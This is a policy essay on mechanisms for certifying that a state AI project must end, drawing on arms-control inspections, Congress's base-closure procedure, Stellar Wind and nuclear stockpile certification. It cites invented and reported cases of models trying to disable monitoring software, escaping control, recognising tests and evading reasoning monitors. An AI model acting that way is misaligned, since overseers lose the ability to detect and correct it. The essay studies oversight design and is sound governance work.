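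Congress faced a similar difficulty with military bases, which members defended because of the jobs they provided. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, which the president had to accept or reject as a whole. Once the president accepted the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Congress did not pass one in any of the four rounds between 1991 and 2005. Members could vote against losing a base at home without stopping the closures.

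An AI law could use the same structure. A scientific board would make the finding, and the project would end 45 days later unless Congress passed a joint resolution to continue it. In the invented example, if the board put the chance of escape at 2%, members who feared the rival more than the model could still save the project, but they would have to vote for it on the record. This protection would be weak if the president's party held both chambers and voted as a bloc, but stronger under divided government, when either chamber could let the project end by not passing the resolution.

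## Giving the decision to an international body

Scientific boards, inspectors general and legislatures belong to the country that runs the project. Presidents have left a board's seats empty and fired inspectors general, and a party that controls the legislature may protect its own leader's program. A single government would find it harder to weaken or control an international body in these ways. An international body could also apply the same trigger to a rival state's project, which no national certifier can do.

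Arms control agreements usually divide the work among three groups. Inspectors visit sites and report what they find, a board of member states decides whether those facts amount to a breach, and a political body, often the UN Security Council, decides how to respond. Unless other countries use force, the accused state has to carry out any stop itself, because it controls its own factories.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works this way. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using civilian nuclear material to make them. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board makes the formal finding, calls on the state to correct the problem, and reports the state to the Security Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the board can take these three steps together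 or one after another. In Iran's case, 15 months passed between the finding and the report to the Security Council.

### Iran and the atomic agency

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, for a full account of undeclared nuclear material in Iran and whether his inspectors could still check that Iran was not diverting nuclear material. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), went to member states on May 31. The inspectors concluded that three of the four sites they investigated had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. They still had no explanation for uranium traces at two of the four, according to The Jakarta Post (2025). But they found no evidence of a current secret program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

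Iran disputed the report in its official reply, *INFCIRC/1297*, writing that its security services had found new clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. It also objected to the inspectors discussing its uranium enriched to 60%, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit.

On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The breach was Iran's failure since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material, according to a Reuters report in the Kyabram Free Press. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The preamble to its resolution (IAEA, 2025) lists five earlier resolutions since 2020 that called on Iran to cooperate.

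Grossi had warned earlier that week that his inspectors could not determine whether Iran's program was "exclusively peaceful" (UN Geneva, 2025). The board could still act because it treated the missing explanations as the breach, which in effect put the burden of proof on Iran. A treaty on AI could do the same. In the invented example, international inspectors might be unable to tell whether the chance of escape was 3% or 0.2%, but they could still certify that the managers had withheld the test logs.

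### What followed the finding

Iran immediately responded that it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its *GOV/2026/33* (2026).

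Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. In November 2025 the board passed another resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran canceled an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began in February 2026. In June the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

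The board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, by a vote of 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. One country could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

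The Security Council met in October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any sanctions there, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

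The board's vote may not have caused the Israeli attack, since rumors of an attack were circulating before the vote. But an AI certifier should expect a rival state to use its finding to justify force, and the accused state to shut inspectors out. The certifier would then know less than it did before the finding.

The same procedure had more effect in 2006. The board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when it refused. The inspectors and the board did much the same job both times. The difference was that in 2006 no permanent member of the council used its veto.

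The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any country in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. The procedure worked because, as with a resolution of approval in Congress, the sanctions relief would end unless a vote continued it.

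### A president who declined to certify

American law gave the 2015 deal a second certifier. The IAEA reported on whether Iran was keeping its nuclear promises. Separately, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act required the president to certify to Congress every 90 days that:

- Iran was transparently, verifiably and fully implementing the deal;
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had since corrected it;
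- Iran had done nothing, openly or covertly, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons program;
- suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's steps to end its illicit nuclear program, and vital to US national security.

President Trump made this certification twice in 2017. On October 13 he declined to make it again, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was meeting its commitments. He accused Iran of "multiple violations" (Fisch and Boucher, 2017, *President Trump 'Decertifies' the JCPOA*). But his stated reason for withholding the certification was that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to the limits on Iran's program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Sets U.S. Up to Violate Iran Deal*.

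The fourth condition made this possible. The first three are mostly about what Iran did, so the inspectors' reports would have been strong evidence against a president who claimed that Iran had failed them. The fourth is about whether the deal was a good bargain for the United States. Iran could fail that condition even if it kept every promise, so inspectors could not prove the president wrong about it.

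Trump's refusal to certify did not end the deal. He restored no sanctions and instead asked Congress to legislate, according to *President Trump Refuses to Certify Iran Nuclear Deal* (Mortlock, Aiyar and Cronin, 2017). The act gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast timetable, but Congress did not do so. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal on his own authority.

In this case a loosely worded condition let a president reject an arrangement that the inspectors thought was working. Like Nunn-McCurdy's national security finding, a similar condition in an AI law could let a head of government continue a dangerous project even after accepting everything the inspectors reported.

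### The Syria inspectorate

In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Its inspectors worked for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. OPCW investigators were already checking whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria's civil war. The new inspectors were to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" who was responsible, even if it was a government.

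The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2017) counted four attacks attributed to the Syrian government and two attributed to the Islamic State group. One of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed dozens of people.

Russia was an ally of the Syrian government, but it had voted to create the inspectorate. On October 24, 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due, Russia vetoed a resolution to renew the inspectors' mandate, which 11 of the 15 council members had voted for. It wanted to discuss the report before voting on renewal, according to the Gulf Times. When the report blamed the Syrian government, Russia rejected it and argued that the inspectors had to change their methods, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

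Further attempts to renew the panel's mandate failed on November 16. The next day Russia vetoed a 30-day extension, and the mandate expired, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017).

Some of Russia's criticism had substance. For example, the inspectors had not visited Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous. But Russia cast its first veto before it had seen the report, so its objections to the findings cannot fully explain that vote.

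The inspectorate was easy to end because its mandate was temporary and the Security Council had to vote to renew it. In June 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame. No country has a veto in the OPCW, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian government for more attacks. An AI treaty could likewise give its certifier a permanent mandate that does not need the Security Council's renewal.

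### A draft treaty on superintelligence

No treaty in force lets an international body stop a state AI project, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted one that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would agree not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

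The draft's main trigger is the measured number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized run over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what its managers intended.

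DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban permits. A state project racing to build AGI would almost certainly break the limit unless it got a special exemption.

For the smaller runs that the draft allows, it divides the decisions as follows:

- A technical body reviews the training code and data and tests the models. It can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities or behavior.
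- Inspectors representing the United States and China work at the training site. Both countries' inspectors must approve a run in writing before it starts.
- An executive council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, approves surprise inspections and decides whether a country has broken the agreement. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto any decision of the technical body.

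Under these rules, either superpower can block the other from starting a run but cannot make it stop one already under way. Suppose the invented project's country and its rival are the two council members, and the project plans a run small enough to be legal. If the rival's inspectors see the safety team's estimate of 3% before training starts, they can refuse to sign, and training does not begin. If they learn of it a week into training, the technical body can order a pause, but the project's government can veto the order.

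Once the council approves a surprise inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. But this approval, too, requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had violated the agreement, because the articles on disputes do not stop a council member from voting on its own case.

Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards against a cheating superpower. The United States and China would each verify compliance through their own intelligence agencies. Any country with "credible evidence" of a violation could then take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on the project to military strikes as a last resort. The council would review whether these actions complied with the agreement, but a country would not need its permission first, so in the most serious cases each country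 would decide for itself whether a project must be stopped.

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for such actions. Inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium afterward. An attack on a data center could have a similar result, because it would destroy the computers without showing whether someone had already copied the model's weights elsewhere.

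### A company with foreign shareholders

Another approach is to let other countries own part of the project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more publicly traded companies build AGI and sell shares around the world. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. This would be a state AI project only if the host government directed it closely.

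The host government would still decide whether to stop the work. If the company were American, the US government could block a product or shut down development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. Foreign governments could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home, or press the US government through diplomacy, but none of this would let them certify that the work had to end.

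Foreign shareholders might have little voting power. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares that could go to founders carry 1,000. A founder with 1,001 special shares would outvote a foreign fund with a million ordinary ones.

Bostrom also mentions two stronger powers. If some of the company's data centers were in other countries, those governments could seize them as a last resort. Governments could also share control of a remote switch that disables essential AI hardware when enough of them agree. For example, five governments might each hold a key, and any three could shut the machines down. The host could not block a shutdown alone, which is an advantage over the MIRI draft's veto. But Bostrom mentions the switch only in passing and does not say which conditions would justify its use or who would certify that they had been met.

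He considers a UN-run project more inclusive but doubts that today's powerful governments would agree to one. He also thinks that many international organizations are too slow to run a competitive AGI project. If so, they might be too slow to certify a danger within 60 days. The IAEA's board could hold a single vote in that time, but it took five years of resolutions to reach its finding on Iran.

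### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a body of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the panel has no power to stop AI projects. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from universities, companies, governments and other organizations.

The panel may assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025) requires it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It can add briefs on particular subjects when it thinks they are needed. It gives updates up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

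The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, so it could not recommend that a particular project end. It reviews existing research and has no mandate to inspect laboratories or demand secret test results. The EU's scientific panel has more influence over a particular model because it can send an alert to a regulator.

The UN panel could still help a certifier elsewhere by publishing a brief on how to estimate the chance that a model escapes human control, including where scientists disagree. In the invented example, a national board could then compare the safety team's and the managers' methods with a standard that neither side had written.

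### Would a government accept a foreign certifier?

The best reason for a government to accept an international certifier is that its rival would have to accept it too. If international inspectors could confirm that both countries had stopped, the argument that stopping gives a rival the lead would be much weaker.

The most obvious objection is that a rival may learn how to build a dangerous model from the code and test logs used to show the danger. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would examine this material at the training site and could not remove data. But the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, so each would receive information about the other's projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information but think the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk.

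The IAEA is only a partly encouraging precedent. The countries that must accept its full inspections have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires neither the inspections nor the promise from the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. An AI treaty would require those two countries to accept inspections of the kind of strategic program that the nuclear treaty let them keep closed.

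Governments might also call for a halt to hurt a competitor. A country that was behind in AI would gain if inspectors stopped the leader's project and left its own running. Iran's opponents proposed the resolutions against it, and its partners Russia and China voted against them. The board's finding could still be correct, but a government that expected its rivals to vote against it would have a reason to refuse the treaty.

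A rule that every finding stops all members' projects would reduce this temptation, because the accuser would have to stop too. But false alarms would do more harm, and a country that was behind might still welcome a shared stop if it expected to lose the race. Another option is to leave the finding to scientists from countries without a large AI project, though the leading powers might not trust them with the evidence.

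Vetoes are the hardest problem. Russia used one to close the Syria inspectorate, and the threat of vetoes has kept the Security Council from acting on the latest report about Iran. The United States and China, the countries most likely to run an advanced state AI project, both have a veto in the Security Council and would also have one under the MIRI draft.

A treaty could reverse the veto, as the 2015 Iran deal did, so that a project may continue only while both countries agree. The MIRI draft applies this rule to the start of a training run. But each country could then stop the other's project for any reason, including a dishonest one. If both must instead agree before a project stops, each can protect its own project, however dangerous. No voting rule between two rivals avoids both problems, which makes a neutral third party very valuable but also hard to agree on.

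Rivals could more easily accept an international body that certified only facts it could measure. Its inspectors could count chips, check how much computing a training run had used, and report whether a project had refused them access. A national board could estimate the chance of escape, which would require seeing far more secret material. The inspectors could also confirm that a closed project's data center was shut down, but they would find it much harder to rule out a hidden copy of the weights.

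## Getting secret evidence to the certifier

Any certifier would need evidence held by the project, and most of it would probably be secret. Governments restrict classified information to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. They also divide the most sensitive programs into compartments. Even an official with the highest clearance can't see the information in a compartment without being "read in", which usually means getting separate approval, attending a briefing and signing a nondisclosure agreement.

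In the invented example, the managers could use these rules to weaken the certifier without breaking any law. They could leave its staff waiting for clearances until most of the 60 days had passed. They could put the test logs in one compartment and the details of the model's safeguards in another, so almost nobody could compare them. They could also decide which tests to run. If the certifier still found that the chance of escape exceeded 1%, the managers could reply that it had not seen everything. The certifier would struggle to answer that, because it can't judge the importance of documents it doesn't know about.

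A government can also say it has informed the legislature when it has told very few members. In the United States, the narrowest briefings go to the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber of Congress, and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

### Stellar Wind

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to conduct surveillance inside the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, collected the content of international calls and messages. It also collected metadata (records of who contacted whom) in bulk.

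Each of Bush's authorizations expired after about 45 days, so officials had to justify the program again and again. He signed 43 of them between October 2001 and December 2006, according to the full report of the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) of five agencies. The inspectors general also published a summary, *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The two documents describe how a renewal worked in the early years:

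1. CIA analysts assessed the current terrorist threat. At first they had no access to the program and didn't know how officials would use their work.
2. The CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph recommending renewal, based on text that the White House had supplied.
3. CIA lawyers checked that the memo made a compelling case. If it didn't, they asked the analysts for more information about threats.
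4. The CIA director and the secretary of defense signed the memo.
5. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised whether the threat was serious enough to make searches without a warrant reasonable under the Constitution.
6. The attorney general certified the authorization's "form and legality", and the president signed it.

No CIA director refused to sign. Staff who worked on the later assessments called them "scary memos" and understood that the program would probably continue if they described a threat. They had good evidence of one, and the inspector general who examined their work considered the process reasonable. But the early memos didn't routinely assess whether the program was helping. Officials kept confirming that al-Qaeda was dangerous, which few people doubted. An AI certifier could likewise keep confirming every 45 days that a rival state was close behind.

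The program's legality was a harder question, and very few people could examine it. John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions supporting the program and was the only lawyer in that office with access to it until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of Yoo's work from the press. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program, and the White House never granted his request to give his deputy access.

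Fear of leaks can't fully explain why Yoo's supervisor wasn't read in, because that would have added only one person. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA Inspector General, more than 500 people had access by June 2002, but only three of them worked at the Justice Department outside the FBI.

The NSA's own lawyers could not read Yoo's opinion either. When the agency's general counsel asked for it, the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The agency's inspector general had no access to the program until August 2002, and Addington later refused to show him the opinion too. The inspector general found this "odd", though he and the lawyers said it did not stop them from overseeing the program. Most NSA operations staff could not read the president's authorization, and investigators named this as a primary cause of two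 early violations.

The court that handles intelligence surveillance had little more access. Until January 2006, its presiding judge was the only sitting member who knew about the program. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly unsuccessfully asked for more of her colleagues to be given access to it. She could read a letter about the program's legal basis at the White House but could not keep a copy.

Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, said that no one in about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff suggested stopping the program. Their silence is weak evidence that they approved. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the program without consulting staff or lawyers, which the secrecy rules prevented.

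### The refusal of March 2004

Other lawyers found the flaws in Yoo's opinions when they read them. Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role as adviser on the program, and Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel. They noticed that Yoo had left out a provision of the 1978 act that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That provision suggested that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime, which Yoo had denied. They also concluded that he had not accurately described some of what the NSA was doing.

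On March 6, 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that some activities had to stop. Ashcroft had just gone into the hospital, so his new deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general. Cheney warned Comey that refusing to certify the program would risk "thousands" of lives, but Comey still refused.

On March 10, White House officials briefed the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the group had agreed that the program should continue. Rockefeller and two other Democrats who attended denied this. That evening, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the new authorization to Ashcroft, who was in intensive care. According to Comey, Ashcroft explained his objections and told them that Comey was the attorney general.

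Bush renewed the program the next day without the Justice Department's signature, and Gonzales certified it instead. No law required the attorney general to sign. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and FBI Director Robert Mueller told Bush that he might resign too. On March 17 Bush decided to change some activities and end others.

The Week's *How the NSA won its war* reports that the activity Comey objected to was the bulk collection of internet data, and that it continued only after officials added limits. Kollar-Kotelly approved the collection of internet metadata that July, with restrictions on who could search it and how.

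Much of this account comes from the officials who objected, because Yoo, Ashcroft and Addington did not give interviews to the inspectors general. But Gonzales did, and the signed authorizations support the main sequence of events. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on one lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate", and that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's legal review.

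The refusal apparently succeeded because several senior officials were ready to leave at once, and their departure would have been hard to explain to the public. But the managers of an AI project might welcome the resignation of a board of skeptical professors.

### The stockpile letters

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so it needs other ways to tell whether its aging weapons still work. The U.S. Code requires the officials who know the weapons best to give their judgment in writing every year:

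- The directors of the three national security laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) assess the weapon types for which they are responsible. The commander of US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, makes a separate assessment.
- Each director sets up at least one "red team", which includes experts from the other two laboratories and challenges the assessment.
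- By December 1, the directors and the commander report whether an underground nuclear test is necessary. If the answer is yes, they must specify the test and explain why nothing else would settle the matter. The directors must also summarize and discuss what the red teams found.
- By February 1, the secretaries of defense and energy send the reports to the president "without change". They may attach comments.
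- By March 15, the president forwards everything to Congress. If the president misses this deadline, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30.

Under these rules, a secretary who dislikes a report can disagree with it but can't soften it, and a president can't withhold it by doing nothing. In 2004, by contrast, the White House gave the Gang of Eight its own account of the Justice Department's objections. A law of December 2024 also requires the directors to notify Congress directly within 15 days of determining that a federal regulation could make it harder to maintain the stockpile without explosive tests.

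The directors may not be impartial, because they run the laboratories whose work they assess. A director who called for a test would be admitting that the laboratory's simulations and experiments could not answer the question. A director might also exaggerate a problem to win money for new research. The red teams help, but their members work for laboratories with the same main funder. Congress seems to have shared some of these concerns, because it once required an outside panel to review the certification process every year.

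As far as is publicly known, no director has ever reported that a test was necessary. That may simply mean the weapons are sound, but outsiders can't check because the reports go to the president and Congress only in classified form.

The laboratory directors have the access that most of the Justice Department's lawyers lacked in 2001, but they are less independent. If an AI law copied this system exactly, the managers in the invented example would certify their own estimate of 0.2%. The safety team's estimate of 3% would reach the legislature only if that team served as the red team or the red team agreed with it. This could matter soon, because the Genesis Mission already involves Livermore. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by the campaign group Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, calls the work there the "next oversight gap".

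### Standing clearances from outside the project

An AI law could require an office outside the project, such as a panel of judges, to give security clearances to the certifier's members and staff before the first training run. Their access would cover every compartment, including any that the project created later. The project's managers could report a concern about a particular person, but the outside office would decide whether that person got access.

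Every extra person who sees the evidence could leak it, and someone with access to every compartment is a better target for spies than an engineer with access to one. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, conclude from more than 100 interviews that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories. Parts of their report are redacted, so readers can't fully check that claim, but the threat is plausible enough that a certifier's staff should be small. Harris and Harris also want a national project to have strong oversight, with controls like those on nuclear weapons so that no one person or group can use the technology unchecked.

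The added risk depends partly on how many people already know the secrets. The US government had cleared 3,033 people for Stellar Wind by January 2007. If an AI project had cleared as many people, a certifier with five members and 15 staff would raise the total by less than 1%.

Restricting access can also do harm. The inspectors general found that secrecy had made Stellar Wind less effective, according to Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015). CIA officials said that too few working-level staff had access, and some FBI agents complained that the leads they received lacked detail.

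The law could also bar managers from relying on evidence they withhold, which would deal with the claim that the certifier has not seen everything. If the managers in the example said that their 0.2% estimate depends on a safeguard in a closed compartment, they would have to open the compartment, or the certifier would disregard the safeguard. This could force the project to reveal something it had good reason to protect, such as a safeguard based on intelligence from a spy in the rival's project. The certifier could limit the damage by sending only one or two members to examine the safeguard, though their colleagues would then have to trust them.

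### Models, logs and tests

A clearance only makes someone eligible to see the evidence. If the certifier still has to request each document, managers can delay, as they did in several of the cases involving inspectors general. Giving the certifier's staff their own terminals at the project's site would be better, because they could use the model and read its logs without asking. The system would automatically copy every log to storage that managers could not edit. The same access should cover contractors, since the Energy Department used Order 140.1 to restrict a nuclear safety board's contact with them.

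As with international inspections, the logs could help a rival, and a second copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. Keeping both copies at the same guarded site would reduce that risk, as would a ban on removing data, like the one in the MIRI draft. Staff who only need to read results should have no way to copy the model's weights.

Logs cover only the tests that somebody chose to run. The stockpile law is a useful model here because it lets the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency create "dual validation teams" from a laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for the warhead. These teams have access to all the data from monitoring and past underground tests, and they must do their own calculations and experiments.

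An AI certifier could have a similar team, with a guaranteed share of the project's computing time. The team would keep its tests secret from the managers until it ran them, so that nobody could train the model to pass them. In the example, the managers say they have fixed the fault that let the model try to disable its monitoring software. To check this, the team could repeat those tests and try new versions of them.

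The right to test the model creates the largest security risk. Testers sometimes need to retrain a model to uncover hidden abilities, which requires much deeper access than reading logs. If a model can design a pathogen, a test that shows this would also produce instructions that someone could steal. A test of whether a model can escape could help it do so if the containment failed. The team would need isolated machines, and two people should have to approve any test that changes the weights. These precautions would slow the work, and the certifier has only 60 days.

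### A public answer with a secret annex

Legislators and voters need to know what the certifier decided, even if they can't see all the evidence. The 2009 review of Stellar Wind shows one way to inform them. The inspectors general gave Congress a classified report and published a summary that described the refusal of March 2004 in detail but left out most of what the NSA had been doing.

The summary let the public judge how officials had behaved, but not whether the disputed activities were justified. The government released a partly declassified version of the full report only in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it, according to DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2011 the department released only eight partial sentences of Yoo's 21-page 2001 opinion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Will Not Declassify 2001 Opinion on Surveillance* (2011).

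An AI law could require the certifier to publish a short statement of whether the project has met the trigger, how each member voted, and whether the project supplied everything the certifier asked for. The law should declare this statement unclassified, because otherwise officials could classify the finding along with the evidence. The certifier would put the rest in a secret annex and send it unaltered to a fixed group of legislators and their cleared staff. The annex can matter a great deal. In METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, evidence left out of the public version affected METR's conclusions.

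Even a one-word finding can reveal secret information. A rival that sees a "yes" learns that the project has a model, or is about to train one, that the project's own government considers dangerous. Its spies might then try to steal the model before the project ends. The timing of a finding can also reveal that someone has raised an alarm. A "no" would reveal much less if the certifier published a finding every three months, whether or not there had been a warning. But the certifier would have to publish an urgent "yes" without waiting for the next scheduled date.

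A one-word "no" is safer to publish but harder to trust, because readers can't tell from it whether the certifier was careful. The law could require an outside office to review the annex on a set date, perhaps five years later, and release what no longer needs protection.

### Protecting staff who disagree

Comey and Goldsmith could object inside the government or resign, but they could not lawfully explain the program's problems to the public. An AI law could let any engineer send secret evidence directly to the certifier, and let any member of the certifying body attach a dissent to the annex. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that AI companies try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. The managers of a state project could do the same to engineers who contact the certifier, unless the law protected them.

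Warnings also have to arrive quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. Any official could write a message, and the NSA sent it to all the intended recipients at once. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If an AI project's system sent every warning to the certifier and the managers together, no manager could hold one back.

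Such a channel would collect descriptions of the project's worst weaknesses in one place, so it would be very valuable to a spy. An insider could also use it to move secrets to an office with weaker security, or to set off false alarms. Recording who sent each message would help investigators catch spies, but also help managers find out who had complained. A security officer outside the project could hold the names and release them only with a judge's approval.

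If the invented project had all of these rules, the certifier's staff could open the logs on the first day, see the safeguards behind the managers' 0.2% estimate, and spend most of the 60 days running their own tests. The managers could no longer say that the certifier had missed something, but they could still argue that it had misread the evidence. The safety team might still estimate 3% from the same logs.

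## Deciding when the evidence is disputed

Competent people may read the same logs differently, so the law should specify how likely a danger must be before the project ends, and how many members of a certifying board must judge it to be that likely.

Evidence about the danger of AI is easy to dispute because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training improved the behavior or only taught the models to do well on the tests.

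### What outside reviewers could conclude in 2026

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The company considers severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely", and thinks it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it existed.

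Readers have to attach numbers to phrases like these to compare them with a 1% limit, and two readings that both seem fair can lead to opposite decisions. If one reader takes the first phrase to mean 2% and the second to mean that safeguards would work 60% of the time, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.8% and the project continues. If another reader chooses 5% and 55%, the remaining chance is 2.25% and the project ends.

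METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. This makes their agreement much less useful to a certifier, because they might have judged the risk to be low even if it wasn't.

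The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so better access might have helped. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI would speed up AI research itself. This time Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

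METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) helps explain why access to private evidence did not produce a firmer answer. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. Deciding whether a termination trigger has been met requires the same sort of judgment as deciding whether Anthropic's threshold has been crossed, so the law would have to specify whether it is enough that the trigger has plausibly been met.

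A reviewer can also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February report, found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A certifier in that position would have an inadequate safety case for a model that might well be safe, and would have to rule against the project if the project bore the burden of proof.

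### Models that recognize tests

A test of a model's behavior is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with a dangerous aim could then hide it by behaving well in every test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's November models, covers this problem. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

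Researchers often detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by reading the model's written reasoning. A model that writes down less of its reasoning may therefore seem less aware than it is. Transformer, a news site about AI, raises this possibility for GPT-6 Astra and quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model before release. Apollo concluded that, given the model's awareness, low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against alignment.

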